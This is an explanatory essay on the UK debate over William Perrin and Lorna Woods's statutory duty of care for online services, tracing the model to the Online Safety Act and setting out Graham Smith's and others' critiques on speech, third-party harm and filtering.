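# Critiques of William Perrin's duty of care model for online services and AI

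## What Perrin and Woods proposed

In 2018 William Perrin and Lorna Woods proposed that Parliament should make social media companies operating in the United Kingdom owe their users a duty of care, enforced by a regulator. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care to prevent certain kinds of harm to certain people. Employers owe one to their staff, and shopkeepers to their customers. The government took up the idea in 2019, and in 2023 Parliament passed the Online Safety Act, which places safety duties on online services. People who doubt that safety law is suited to regulating speech have steadily opposed the proposal, and the argument has since spread to AI systems such as chatbots.

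Perrin is a former senior civil servant who helped create Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. Woods, a former solicitor, is a professor of internet law at the University of Essex. Graham Smith, a leading critic of their proposal, is an internet lawyer who writes the blog Cyberleagle.

### Duties made by judges and duties made by Parliament

Judges developed the general duty of care case by case in the law of negligence. *Online harm reduction* (Woods and Perrin, 2019) lists four things that a person suing in negligence must establish: the defendant owed her a duty to avoid the injury she complains of, the defendant's conduct fell below the standard of reasonable care, that failure caused the damage, and the damage was not too remote or unforeseeable. If she succeeds, the court awards her compensation. This process depends on a victim who is willing to sue and can afford to.

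In negligence cases, courts seldom hold a defendant liable for what third parties do, and they are reluctant to compensate mental injury short of a recognised psychiatric illness. If several hundred strangers abused a woman on a social media platform, she could win against the platform only by showing that it owed her a duty in respect of those strangers, that her distress amounted to an illness, and that some failing of the company caused it.

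Parliament can instead write a duty of care into an Act, deciding who owes the duty, to whom, for which harms and at what level of care. It can also give enforcement to a regulator, which can judge whether a company's precautions were good enough without having to trace one person's injury to one failing. In either form, the duty requires sufficient care rather than a perfect record, as Perrin and Woods (2018) explained to lay readers in *Reducing harm in social media through a duty of care*.

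### Premises and workplaces

The proposal drew on two existing bodies of law. One is occupiers' liability, which covers injury to visitors and damage to their property. The Occupiers' Liability Act 1957 replaced judge-made rules with a single "common duty of care". Anyone who occupies or controls premises must take reasonable care to see that the people they invite or permit to enter will be reasonably safe in using the place for the purpose of their visit. The duty covers dangers from the state of the premises and from what people do or fail to do there.

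How much care is reasonable depends on the visitor. An occupier must expect children to be less careful than adults, but can expect an electrician to guard against the ordinary risks of electrical work. A warning sign protects the occupier only if it was enough to make the visitor reasonably safe, and the occupier owes no duty over risks that the visitor willingly accepted. Parliament wrote this duty, but it has no regulator, and victims enforce it by suing.

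The other source, and the main model for the proposal, is the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. It contains a set of linked duties and specifies who owes each one and to whom.

| Section of the 1974 Act | Who owes the duty | To whom | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Employers | Their employees | Health, safety and welfare at work, including safe equipment, training and supervision |
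| 3 | Employers and some self-employed people | Anyone else whom the business may affect | No exposure to risks to health or safety |
| 4 | Those who control non-domestic premises | People who work there but are not their employees | Safe premises, entrances, exits and equipment |
| 6 | Designers, manufacturers, importers and suppliers of articles for use at work or of fairground equipment | People who use, clean or maintain the article, and fairground customers | Safe design, testing, research into risks, and information for those supplied |
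| 7 | Employees | Themselves and others | Reasonable care, and co-operation with the employer |

Most of these duties apply only "so far as is reasonably practicable". *The law*, a guide from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator that enforces the Act, defines this as balancing the level of risk against the money, time or trouble needed to control it. An employer can therefore omit a precaution if the expense or effort would be grossly disproportionate to a small risk. Section 6 also excludes any risk that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

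Employers assess their own risks and choose their own precautions. For very dangerous work, such as work with explosives, they may first need a licence or the regulator's consent. HSE can investigate, order improvements, prohibit an activity and, as a last resort, prosecute. An injured worker can sue for negligence, but a breach of the general duties in the table does not by itself give her a claim.

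Perrin and Woods admired how well the employer's duty in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 had lasted. Most of the offices and factories of 1974 have gone, but the duty still works because Parliament specified the outcome and let employers decide how to achieve it. They thought a law for social media would need to do the same, since no legislator could write a rule for everything people do on a platform.

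### The model of April 2019

Earlier debate was about whether a platform is a publisher, responsible for what it prints, or a mere carrier of other people's messages. Woods and Perrin thought that neither description fitted and that both led back to judging content item by item, which is unworkable on a large network. They compared a social network to a public or quasi-public place, "like an office, bar, or theme park", that a company has created and hundreds of millions of people visit. Critics reject this comparison.

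Woods and Perrin base the duty of care on the choices companies make about their services. A company writes its terms of service, builds the software that selects what each user sees, and decides how much to spend on enforcing its own rules. Woods and Perrin took from the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig the idea that code is the architecture of the online world, making some behaviour easy and some impossible. *Internet Harm Reduction*, their January 2019 update, concludes that those who make such choices should be responsible for the reasonably foreseeable risks (Woods and Perrin, 2019). The duty is therefore systemic. It concerns how a company designs and runs its service, and the regulator would take no part in decisions about individual posts.

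The duty would fall on services that let users communicate with one another and that display users' posts to the public or to a large group. It would not cover the press and broadcasters, which have their own rules, or private communication, which Woods and Perrin understood as essentially one person writing to another. It would cover messaging services with large or public groups. They left open whether it should cover search engines. In their evidence to the *House of Lords Communications Committee Inquiry* (Woods and Perrin, 2018), they had limited the duty to services with more than a million UK users. They dropped that threshold in January 2019, after others pointed out that children can come to terrible harm on a small network. They compared the wider duty to food hygiene rules, which apply to even the smallest sandwich shop.

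Woods and Perrin adapted the wording of the duty from the 1974 Act. An operator would have to keep its users free from harm arising from the operation or use of the service, so far as is reasonably practicable. A second part of the duty, modelled on section 3, would protect non-users whom the service may affect. Their example is a woman whose former partner posts intimate pictures of her on a site she has never joined.

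The duty would cover harms that a company could reasonably foresee. Some risks are obvious because the harm has happened before in similar circumstances, and a company could work out others if it thought about them. It would have to take reasonable steps against both. How much it must do would depend on its size and resources, the severity and likelihood of the harm, and who uses the service. A general network open to children should tolerate very little harmful behaviour, as a family theme park does. A site for fans of one sports team might permit lawful language that would be out of place on the general network.

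Parliament would name the main kinds of harm in the statute:

- harmful threats, including intimidation, threats to kill, sexual threats and hate crime, which Woods and Perrin would extend to misogyny
- economic harms, such as scams, identity theft and the sale of counterfeit goods
- harms to national security, meaning violent extremism, terrorism and cyber warfare by states
- emotional harm that falls short of psychiatric injury, for instance when many people abuse one person or when a company makes its service intentionally addictive
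- harm to young people, such as bullying, grooming and exposure to disturbing material
- harms to justice and democracy, including disinformation, interference with trials and the intimidation of people who take part in politics

The list is deliberately open-ended. The regulator would fill in the detail through a code, after consultation, and companies would also have to deal with foreseeable harms that were not listed. A harm need not be criminal to count. Several items on the list are already crimes, but Woods and Perrin wanted companies to act before behaviour reached that point. They also counted harm from software and business processes, as well as from content. Some people thought "harm" too vague for a statute. Woods and Perrin replied that Ofcom had policed "offensive and harmful material" in broadcasting under a 2003 Act.

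The model works through a repeating procedure that Perrin and Woods called the harm reduction cycle. The regulator draws up a template for measuring harm and consults on it. Each company measures the harm on its own service, by sampling rather than constantly monitoring everyone, and publishes the result as a baseline. It then publishes a plan setting out what it has already changed, what it will change next, how long that should take, and how far it expects the figures to fall. Users, victims' groups and the regulator comment. After an interval, the company measures again. If harm has fallen, it builds on what worked. If not, it must make a new plan, and the regulator may conclude that the company is in breach of its duty.

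To reduce fraud, a service that hosts local selling groups might survey its members on how often they encounter scams, introduce checks on new sellers and handle complaints faster, and then repeat the survey. Besides removing posts, Woods and Perrin suggest risk assessments before a new feature launches, age verification, controls that let users limit what they see and who can reach them, and regular reports on complaints. They argue that a company that merely waited for users to report problems would not be doing enough.

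Perrin and Woods chose Ofcom as the regulator, mainly to save time. Ofcom had taken three years to go from proposal to operation, at a cost of £120 million in 2018 prices, and they did not want to wait that long for a new body. They also considered HSE, which had the right experience of managing risk but little knowledge of online business. Ofcom would be independent of ministers and the industry, and the larger companies would pay most of its costs.

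The regulator's heaviest regular sanction would be a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, a scale taken from data protection law. It could also issue enforcement notices, or make a company show all its users an account of its breach. Woods and Perrin were warier of prison for directors, and of blocking a whole service, because a block silences everyone on the platform for faults in one part of it. By late 2019 they had accepted blocking as a reserve power. *Draft Online Harm Reduction Bill*, by Woods, Perrin and Walsh, would allow it where a breach carries a risk of serious harm or a company ignores an enforcement notice.

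Individuals could not sue under the new duty. In May 2018 Perrin and Woods had said that people could sue if they showed a systemic failing rather than a single bad post. But by April 2019 they had concluded that few people could afford to, that claimants would add systemic complaints to ordinary lawsuits, and that companies and courts would face overlapping proceedings. They suggested that approved advocacy groups should be able to bring a "super-complaint" to the regulator instead. Existing rights, such as suing for defamation or going to the police, would remain.

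### Who pays, and how much proof

Two principles from environmental policy support the model. "Polluter pays" means that whoever causes pollution should bear its cost. A factory that empties waste into a river makes its goods more cheaply than it should, because people downstream pay part of the production cost, which economists call an external cost. In their evidence to the Lords, Woods and Perrin describe online harms in the same terms, saying that the company earns the revenue while victims, families and public services bear the damage. A duty to prevent harm moves the cost back to the company, giving it a financial reason to design its service differently. The model's cycle of testing, investing and testing again also comes from pollution control.

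Woods and Perrin drew on the precautionary principle because it is hard to prove that a platform causes a given harm. They note that companies may change their software more than once a day, that outsiders cannot see most of the changes, and that long controlled trials are nearly impossible without the company's co-operation. They used guidance on the principle that the Interdepartmental Liaison Group on Risk Assessment (ILGRA), a UK government body, published in 2002 after the public health controversies of the 1990s, which included BSE in cattle.

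ILGRA set two conditions. There must be good reason to believe that harm may occur to human, animal or plant health or to the environment, and the scientific uncertainty must be so great that nobody can assess the risk with enough confidence to inform the decision. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which scrutinises the evidence for new UK regulation, has since said that "good reason" means, in descending order of strength, evidence of the harm itself, evidence from a comparable activity, or a sound theoretical argument. The RPC also says that a thin evidence base is not enough by itself, and that the government must keep its decision under review as knowledge improves.

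ILGRA meant the principle to let a possibly harmful activity go ahead under supervision, which is why it appealed to Woods and Perrin. They told companies to welcome it as protection against politicians who might otherwise ban things in a moral panic. They wanted it only to guide Parliament and the regulator in deciding which harms to address, while foreseeability and reasonableness would determine what a company had to do about them. In environmental policy, both principles are now among five that the UK government says ministers need to consider.

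### From blog posts to the Online Safety Act

Perrin and Woods took their idea to the Carnegie UK Trust, a charitable foundation, in January 2018 and began publishing it there in blog posts the next month. In May 2018 the government announced that it would legislate on online harms. Over the following winter two parliamentary committees, the Labour Party, the UK's chief medical officers and the children's charity NSPCC backed a statutory duty of care. Perrin and Woods gathered their work into a single paper in April 2019, shortly before the government published its Online Harms White Paper, which proposed such a duty with an independent regulator.

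The government did not introduce a Bill that year, so Woods and colleagues drafted one. Their 60-clause Bill would have amended the Act that already governed Ofcom, and it added harms to consumers and to society at large to those the White Paper covered. The government published its own draft Online Safety Bill in May 2021. Parliament passed the final version in October 2023, with Ofcom as the regulator but without the single general duty that Woods and Perrin had drafted.

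## Does the law of safe premises fit speech?

Supporters of a duty of care for platforms often presented it as extending an existing offline rule to online services. Smith (2019), in *A Ten Point Rule of Law Test*, quotes Jeremy Wright, then culture secretary, who objected to a world that controls harms offline but not "the same harms online", and a House of Lords committee that wanted equal protection online and offline. Smith replied that the proposal would almost certainly go much further than any comparable offline duty. If he is right, its supporters cannot justify it by consistency with offline law and have to defend it as a new kind of obligation.

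He had already made the detailed case in an October 2018 post, *Take care with that social media duty of care*, which the media law blog Inforrm republished. He looked at what owners have to do in Woods and Perrin's own examples, the bar and the theme park, and added a football ground. He concluded that occupiers' duties cover only injury and damage to property, that they rarely require anyone to stop one visitor harming another, and that a person's reaction to words is not an injury in the same sense. Woods and Perrin do not seem to have answered him by name, but their April 2019 paper addresses many of his points and cites two of the same cases.

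### The club, the football ground and the theme park

In Everett v Comojo (2011), a guest at a members' club stabbed two other guests several times. The injured guests claimed that the owners should have taken steps to prevent the attack. The Court of Appeal held that the club owed its guests a duty of care, much like an occupier's duty under the 1957 Act, but had not breached it. Nothing had suggested that the man was about to turn violent, and the club did not have to search people for weapons at the door. A waitress had become uneasy and gone to speak to the manager, but the court thought nobody could have criticised her if she had done nothing.

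How much a club must do depends on its history. The judge suggested that a club might have to search guests if some had brought in weapons before, and might need staff ready to deal with fights if it had a record of them. A club with no such record might only have to train staff to look out for trouble and call security. Woods and Perrin want their duty to work in much the same way, with precautions that increase with the known risk. Smith accepts that the duty is flexible but says it has fixed limits. In this case it covered only physical injury, at a business whose sale of alcohol made violence more likely.

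The owner lost in Cunningham v Reading Football Club. Visiting fans broke lumps of concrete off "appallingly dilapidated" terraces and threw them, injuring a policeman. The club knew that the visiting crowd was very likely to include violent people. Fans had thrown concrete from the same terraces less than four months earlier, and the club had done nothing to make the concrete harder to break off. Smith adds a Scottish case in which a golf club had to compensate a player hit by another golfer's ball, because the club had not put up warning signs where stray balls were a danger.

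He has no judgment to cite for the theme park and reasons from the absence of any rule. The park's owner must keep the place reasonably safe but has "no duty to check what visitors are saying to each other". *Welcome to the Online Regulation Analogy Collection* (Smith, 2021) adds the example of a café owner, who need not stop customers from misinforming each other.

### Harm done by other visitors

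Claims against occupiers are usually about the place itself, such as a broken paving stone that trips a visitor or a badly maintained ride that injures her. But on a social network, most of the harms on Woods and Perrin's list come from other users. In *Speech is not a tripping hazard*, his June 2019 submission on the government's White Paper, Smith argues that the law ordinarily requires people to avoid injuring others, but not to prevent someone else from doing so, even when the injury is physical (reprinted in part in *The Pocket Online Safety Bill*, Smith, 2023).

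The exceptions are narrow. In the cases of the club, the football ground and the golf course, a particular activity or defect created the danger. In other cases the defendant had a special relationship with the victim, as a school has with its pupils, or with the wrongdoer. For example, the courts found a duty where an inmate escaped from a borstal, an institution for young offenders, and damaged someone's property. The owner of a public place normally has neither kind of relationship with visitors.

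Woods and Perrin do not dispute this account of the law. Citing Everett v Comojo, they say that the courts have left open the possibility of liability for what third parties do, but that claimants rarely succeed. They argue, however, that a platform is not a bystander. The landlord of a bar does not decide which remarks reach which customers, whereas a social media company's software does something close to that. They quote Sean Parker, a co-founder of Facebook, who said in 2017 that the aim had been to take up as much of people's time and attention as possible by "exploiting a vulnerability in human psychology". They claim only that software pushes people towards some behaviour and away from other behaviour, not that it dictates what they do. The Carnegie UK Trust made the same case in the International Institute of Communications' *Platforms are public spaces so let's treat them like one*,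 arguing that a developer who can nudge users can also design in safety features.

The Reading case helps Woods and Perrin more than Smith allows. The fans threw the concrete, but the club was liable because it had left the concrete within reach of a crowd it had good reason to fear. If a company knows from earlier incidents that groups use one of its features to flood a single person with abuse, and it leaves the feature unchanged, its position is much like the club's, except that the victim has no physical injury.

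Smith makes a related point about the "polluter pays" argument, in which Woods and Perrin treat the harm that users do as a cost of the company's product. He compares this to confusing the sparks from a locomotive with what the passengers say to each other. The comparison works well for a simple message board. It works less well for a service that selects what each person sees, because that service is more like a railway that also assigns the seats.

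In *Harm Version 4.0*, Smith (2022) conceded that some activities, "around algorithms, perhaps", might create risks that justify a preventive duty by analogy with offline law, though he still objected to the kind of harm it would cover. He argued that any such duty should fall only on platforms that do something to create the risk. The draft Bill instead treated merely hosting public speech as risky, and he complained that this "homeopathically diluted" the idea of a risk-creating activity. The government had estimated that the Bill would cover 24,000 organisations, among them an MP's discussion app and local sports clubs' forums, and that about four in five would have fewer than ten staff.

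This objection also applies to Woods and Perrin, who had dropped their own size threshold. They answer that many internet forums would count as low risk and the duty would hardly affect them. But in Smith's offline cases, a court asks how much care was reasonable only after establishing that the defendant owed a duty, and the defendant owes no duty for most of what visitors do to each other. The argument from design is weakest for a volunteer who runs a forum that lists posts in date order, although even she decides whether adults can send private messages to children.

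Parliament has sometimes held people responsible for what others do. Woods and Perrin cite the Environmental Protection Act 1990, which requires businesses that handle waste to take reasonable steps to stop other people breaking the terms of an environmental permit. Under the same Act, the authorities can prosecute a householder whose builder dumps her rubbish illegally. But she produced the rubbish and chose the builder, so her connection to the builder is closer than a platform's to a stranger who opens an account. The platform's connection is still closer than a theme park's to two people talking on a bench.

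### A duty to prevent what?

Smith uses Caparo v Dickman, a 1990 House of Lords case, to show that a "duty of care" is not a single obligation that Parliament might extend from one setting to another. Lord Bridge said in that case that it is never enough to ask whether one person owes another a duty. A court must also identify "the kind of damage" that the duty exists to prevent. The case is better known for the conditions judges apply before recognising a new duty, which the UK Supreme Court (2023) has described in a published speech as the modern formulation. The harm must be foreseeable, the parties must be close enough in law, and it must be fair, just and reasonable to impose the duty.

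Occupiers' duties cover only injury and damage to property, whereas Woods and Perrin's list of harms extends to emotional harm and damage to democracy. Smith considers whether the duty should cover different harms on a social network because the foreseeable harms there differ from those in a bar. He calls this "an argument from difference, not similarity". It justifies treating the two places differently, so it cannot also rely on their being alike.

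Woods and Perrin's main reply is that they are proposing a statute. Parliament can set different limits from the judge-made ones Smith describes. They had already said that the common law duty would be insufficient in most social media cases, partly because of how courts treat non-physical injury, and they wrote in their 2019 paper that a statute can "cure or ameliorate" such gaps. Smith argues that this "assumes the conclusion", because calling the common law deficient for leaving out emotional harm presupposes that a duty of care ought to cover it, which is the point in dispute. He is right that the existence of a gap is not a reason to fill it. But Woods and Perrin also offer evidence that some of these harms are serious and common. In a 2018 survey by Ofcom and the data protection regulator, for instance, 13 per cent of adult internet users had experienced scams, fraud or identity theft.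 Such evidence has to be judged harm by harm, and the comparison with premises does not add to it.

Woods and Perrin also argue from history that Parliament creates statutory duties where the common law falls short, as it did for occupiers in 1957. Smith answers that the 1957 Act removed fine distinctions between kinds of visitor and added no new kinds of harm. The parliamentary speech that Woods and Perrin cite in a footnote supports him. In it, Viscount Kilmuir complains about legal "categories" that get in the way of justice, but says nothing about what counts as harm. The 1957 Act, which simplified an existing duty, is therefore a poor precedent for extending one to distress.

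The 1974 Act looks more promising, because it requires employers to look after the "health, safety and welfare" of their staff, and "welfare" is a broad word. Smith anticipated this argument and pointed out that the Act protects welfare only for employees, while everyone else gets protection for health and safety. A person using a social network seems more like a visitor than a member of staff. Woods and Perrin later suggested otherwise, describing employment as "a contractual relationship akin to the relationship between platform and user", since terms of service bind the user. But a customer who buys a theme park ticket also has a contract, and the 1974 Act does not protect her welfare. Their wording for non-users also goes beyond section 3 of the Act, on which it is modelled. Section 3 protects outsiders from risks to their health or safety, while the proposed duty would keep non-users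 from being "appreciably harmed" in any of the ways on the list.

The 1974 Act supports Woods and Perrin's method of setting a goal and leaving companies to reach it, but gives little support to their list of harms.

### Words and injuries

Smith writes that offensive words are "not akin to a knife in the ribs". A stab wound is an injury whatever the victim thinks of it, but words affect people through their understanding, so two readers of the same post may react in opposite ways. Reading Football Club could have inspected its terraces, but a platform with a duty to prevent distress would have to predict how strangers will react to each other's posts.

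His main authority is Rhodes v OPO, a 2015 Supreme Court decision. Rhodes had written an autobiography that described, bluntly and graphically, the abuse he suffered as a child. Lawyers for his son asked the courts to stop publication, arguing that the book would cause the boy severe distress if he read it. They relied on an old rule, from Wilkinson v Downton, that lets a person sue over psychiatric illness when someone has deliberately caused severe distress. The Court of Appeal thought nothing could justify publishing the book if it was likely to cause the child psychiatric harm, and it granted an injunction that permitted only a toned-down version.

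The Supreme Court reversed that decision. The Court of Appeal had left out the author's interest in telling his story and the public's interest in hearing it. A right to tell the story includes a right to choose the words, and the brutal language was part of what he had to convey. The justices added that no general law forbids publishing facts that will distress another person, even when causing distress is the purpose. Smith concludes that if the law is this careful when one identifiable person sues the author himself, it should be even more careful before making a platform responsible for distress between strangers.

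The justices in Rhodes found it hard to imagine liability for speech that is not "deceptive, threatening or possibly abusive". Much of Woods and Perrin's list fits that description, including scams, threats to kill and hundreds of people attacking one person. Smith himself accepts that words are merely the means by which people groom, harass and intimidate, and that "saying may cross the line into doing". Rhodes therefore protects the memoirist, and by extension someone who writes candidly online about self-harm or an eating disorder, but it does little for someone who sends rape threats to a politician.

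Woods and Perrin reply that, over the previous decade, Parliament and the courts had come to recognise an emotional element in crimes such as stalking, domestic abuse and coercive behaviour. They find it odd that the civil law, which one might expect to be less demanding than the criminal law, still requires a recognised psychiatric illness. They suggest a threshold that would exclude the ordinary annoyances of life, and offer a judge's phrase, "grievous non-physical reaction", as possible wording. This is a good argument for covering abuse aimed at a particular person, which those crimes mostly involve, but a weaker one for covering disturbing material addressed to nobody in particular.

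Woods and Perrin's system would also not depend on predicting each reader's reaction. Companies would count what they call "artefacts", types of content or service features that the regulator's code identifies as likely to cause harm. This makes the duty workable, but someone still has to decide which artefacts are harmful, and for lawful speech that decision is as contestable as before.

In *Content Not Available*, the legal academics Mark Leiser and Edina Harbinja (2019) grant that a duty of care backed by sanctions works well in some settings. They reject it for the harms in the White Paper because it could lead to the blocking of legal content that is only subjectively harmful, with an "unacceptable chilling effect" on expression. Harbinja and Leiser (2022) maintained these objections against the Online Safety Bill. A House of Lords report had given them some hope that Parliament would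 address the concerns about free speech, but the joint committee's report on the draft Bill suggested to them that it would not. The subjectivity of these harms is awkward for any regime based on risk, because risk assessment multiplies how likely a harm is by how bad it would be. A factory inspector can do that for a crushed hand because everyone agrees that it is a harm, but people often disagree about whether a hostile post about religion is harmful at all.

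Leiser and Harbinja's criticism fits some items on Woods and Perrin's list much better than others. Fraud losses, for example, can be counted as readily as industrial injuries. Leiser and Harbinja also object that the White Paper's regulator would lack independence from politicians, a problem Woods and Perrin had tried to avoid in their design. The Carnegie team disagreed with the government's version too. Carnegie UK Trust's June 2019 response, *The Online Harms White Paper*, gives the meaning of the statutory duty of care as its principal concern.

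Smith's best argument against treating speech as a safety hazard comes from his 2019 submission: "A tweet is not a projecting nail to be hammered back into place." Hammering in a nail makes the floor safer for everybody and takes nothing from anyone, whereas taking down a post that upsets some people also takes it away from those who valued it. That is true whether a judge or Parliament creates the duty, so the reply about statute does not answer it. The argument is much weaker against measures that remove nothing lawful, such as checks on new sellers or a setting that stops unknown adults from contacting children.

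### What Parliament may still do

Courts had policy reasons for limiting duties of care, and Smith says these have not "evaporated in a puff of ones and zeros" just because the setting is now the internet. Parliament can override them, but it ought to explain why. One reason, the fear of endless lawsuits over hurt feelings, is much weaker under Woods and Perrin's model, because individuals could not sue. The reluctance to hold one person responsible for another's conduct still applies, as does the concern for lawful speech.

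The government gradually stopped relying on consistency. In *The Online Harms White Paper*, an article for the law firm Bird & Bird, Smith criticised this change, observing that ministers had long promised to treat online and offline conduct alike but that the White Paper now treated the internet as different and in need of its own regime. Yet treating the internet as different is a more honest basis for legislating, since Parliament needs no precedent to create a new duty.

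When the government proposed a general definition of harm in December 2020, Smith (2020), in *The Online Harms edifice takes shape*, called it imperfect but thought it at least allowed "a proper debate on the limits of a duty of care". He still doubted that a regulator should supervise individual speech. Carnegie UK Trust's *Is the regime systemic?* later argued for keeping a single overarching duty, which it said would make clear that an operator's obligation is to the safety of its users.

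How well the law of safe premises fits speech depends on the harm. Grooming and threats of violence are close to what safety law already covers, and a company whose software introduces the offender to the victim has some responsibility for the result. Scams lie outside occupiers' liability, but they cause measurable losses and nobody has a legitimate interest in sending them. The case for a duty of care is hardest to make for lawful posts that distress some readers and inform or comfort others, and for disinformation, which injures society at large. Woods and Perrin can draw almost nothing from the law on bars, football grounds or factories to address these last two harms.

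## Would the duty make platforms remove lawful speech?

Woods and Perrin made the duty systemic partly to avoid the removal of lawful speech. They reasoned that if the law concerns how a service distributes posts, a company can reduce harm without deleting lawful ones. Smith doubts that a company can distribute harmful posts more safely without first deciding which posts are harmful. A feed that keeps showing one user posts about self-harm and a filter that searches for illegal posts illustrate the disagreement.

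### A feed that repeats self-harm posts

In evidence to Parliament in September 2021, Carnegie UK, the foundation behind Woods and Perrin's work, described a person who searches for information about self-harm or suicide. The platform's personalisation software then keeps showing them more. Each post may be lawful and fairly neutral, but someone who makes that search may be unusually easy to influence, and the harm comes from the accumulation. Carnegie UK thought acting against the posts themselves would be disproportionate, because the people who wrote them have no control over the personalisation.

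Smith replied two months later in a post that Inforrm republished. He argued that if repetition is the danger, the platform should limit it for all kinds of content, so that a keen baker would also see fewer posts about cakes. If the platform limits repetition only for self-harm, someone must decide which posts belong in that category, and the duty becomes one about content. He also divided safety duties into three kinds.

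| Kind of duty | How it affects posts | What it might mean for the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Non-content | No direct effect | A simple way to report a problem |
| Content-agnostic | Affects posts whatever they say, including harmless and helpful ones | A limit on how much of any feed one subject can fill |
| Content-related | Targets particular kinds of post, with a risk of catching others | A stricter limit for self-harm posts, or their removal |

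Smith thought a systemic duty would inevitably include a content-related one. He noticed that its supporters quickly moved from discussing systems to discussing categories of content. For example, Carnegie UK complained in the same evidence that the draft Bill did not set out how it would deal with large volumes of racism and misogyny that are not criminal.

His logic is sound, but both options allow measures that burden speakers little. A platform can let every user reset the feed or switch off personalisation, which requires no view about self-harm. Users seem to want this. Research that Ofcom published in September 2026, summarised in the law firm Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, found that UK adults often come across distressing content through personalised feeds without looking for it. They want more control, but also the freedom to engage with material they think important.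 If the platform does single out self-harm posts, mistakes do less harm when it spaces the posts out than when it deletes them. A recovery diary that the software misclassifies stays on its author's page but still loses readers, and a charity trying to reach people in distress would have good reason to object.

The government also told Parliament that regulating systems would itself protect free expression, because Ofcom would not punish a company for one wrong decision. Smith could not see why that would make companies lean towards leaving posts up, when the same tolerance applies to wrongful removals. He added that whether the regulator would penalise a single wrongful removal matters little to the person whose post is removed. The government expected extra content moderation to be the largest cost of compliance, at £1.7 billion over ten years.

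### Woods's answer under Article 10

Woods had addressed the human rights question in December 2019. Article 10 allows a state to restrict expression if the restriction pursues one of the aims listed in the Convention, has a proper basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society. It binds states, so a platform that bans a subject under its own rules does not normally breach anyone's Article 10 rights. Woods accepted that the state may be responsible when the law makes a company act. She thought the state's responsibility was less clear when a duty lets companies choose their own methods.

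She divided online communication into four stages and looked for possible measures at each:

- **Creation.** A platform can remove the counts of likes that encourage people to post something outrageous, a change that Woods thought hardly restricts speech at all.
- **Dissemination.** It can change what it recommends. Pinterest offered people who searched for self-harm some techniques developed with mental health specialists, and this feature left the search results alone.
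- **Engagement.** It can ask a user to reconsider a post that its software thinks hurtful, while leaving her free to publish it. It can also remove the button for sharing a post, so that passing it on takes the small effort of copying it, or give users better tools for blocking each other.
- **Deletion.** It can take the post down, a last resort in Woods's scheme, and should then let both the author and the person who complained appeal.

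Woods thought that concerns about free expression were greatest at the last stage. Earlier measures mostly leave posts available, and freedom of speech does not include a right to the largest possible audience. She concluded that the duty could be compatible with Article 10, depending on the context and the safeguards.

This argument is convincing for prompts and blocking tools, but less so for recommendations. An author has no right to be recommended by a company, but if the state requires companies to recommend a category of lawful speech less, it is restricting that speech and has to justify the restriction. It probably can for self-harm posts, because protecting health is one of the aims for which Article 10 allows restrictions. A requirement to demote disputed political claims would be much harder to defend.

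### A filter for illegal posts

The law intends platforms to remove illegal posts, but identifying them is difficult. Under the draft Bill of 2021, a platform's duty applied once it had "reasonable grounds to believe" that a post was illegal, whereas a criminal court has to be sure. Smith said this threshold built in a bias towards over-removal, because a post can give reasonable grounds for suspicion and still be lawful.

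In *Online Safety Bill*, a submission to the Commons committee examining the Bill, Smith (2022) noted that the government had since deleted the phrase without replacing it with another standard. The Act as passed contains a similar standard. Section 192 requires a service to treat content as illegal if it has "reasonable grounds to infer" that every element of the offence is present, including any necessary intention, and no such grounds to infer that a defence might succeed. The service judges this on the information reasonably available to it.

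That information is often not enough. Jonathan Hall QC, the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, had pointed out that only people, not content, can commit offences. Guilt in terrorism law depends mostly on a person's intention and whether they have a defence. Hall warned that if a platform assumed the intention and the lack of a defence, it would have to treat even a photograph of Buckingham Palace as terrorist content.

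Smith described the result as a "triple bind". A filter that ignores intention, defences and context will remove lawful posts, and one that has to consider them must rely on guesswork. If Parliament meant the filter to catch only posts that are illegal on their face, he could not see why the Bill's list included offences that depend on outside facts. One of these, under the Public Order Act 1986, requires that somebody actually suffered harassment, alarm or distress, which cannot be established when a filter checks a post before anyone has read it. Better software only partly helps, because even a very capable AI model cannot take account of facts it does not have.

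Filtering before publication is also a form of prior restraint, stopping speech before an independent court or tribunal has ruled on its legality. The European Court of Human Rights does not forbid prior restraint, but in Yildirim v Turkey (2012) it said that its dangers call for "the most careful scrutiny". Smith places removal after a complaint between censorship before publication and a court's temporary order, because the post has appeared but no independent tribunal will later consider the merits. He suggests limiting any duty to filter to content that is plainly illegal without further inquiry.

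A hypothetical example shows how much the error rate matters. Suppose users upload 1,000,000 posts, of which 1 per cent are illegal. A filter catches 95 per cent of the illegal posts and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the lawful ones, and the platform removes everything the filter flags.

| Hypothetical result | Illegal posts | Lawful posts |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Removed | 9,500 | 19,800 |
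| Left up | 500 | 970,200 |

About two-thirds of the 29,300 posts the filter removes are lawful, despite its apparent accuracy, because lawful posts far outnumber illegal ones. If only one post in a thousand were illegal, lawful posts would make up about 95 per cent of removals. If instead the filter wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of lawful posts in the original example, it would remove 990 of them, fewer than one in ten of all removals.

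Hash matching, which compares an uploaded file with a database of images already identified as illegal, is the method most likely to achieve such low error rates. Woods considered it far less intrusive than software that analyses everything people write, and it comes close to what Smith would allow. Reed Smith reports that since 30 September 2026 Ofcom's codes have recommended that certain services use it for intimate images shared without consent, with human review and steps to manage false matches. Neither side's argument strongly supports automatic removal for harassment or public order offences.

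### Who counts the lawful posts?

Smith had asked in 2019 whether users could predict what a duty of care would do to their posts. Smith proposed ten tests of whether a proposal is certain enough to count as acceptable law, whatever its merits. The law should make clear:

1. which operators owe the duty
2. to whom they owe it
3. which effects on a person count as harm
4. which speech or conduct counts as causing that harm
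5. how much risk is enough, and to what sort of imagined reader
6. whether the harm must be connected to a feature of the platform
7. what triggers the duty to act
8. what steps the operator must take
9. how many of those steps would affect people whom the speech would not harm
10. whether a risk to lawful speech can cancel the duty, and how great a risk

Woods and Perrin's model does fairly well on the first two and leaves much of the rest to the regulator. Smith objected that a regulator "is not an alchemist" and cannot turn a vague law into a certain one. Carnegie UK pointed out that the courts have accepted how Ofcom judges harm in broadcasting. But broadcasters have compliance staff, whereas the people who would need to predict Ofcom's view of harm online are ordinary users.

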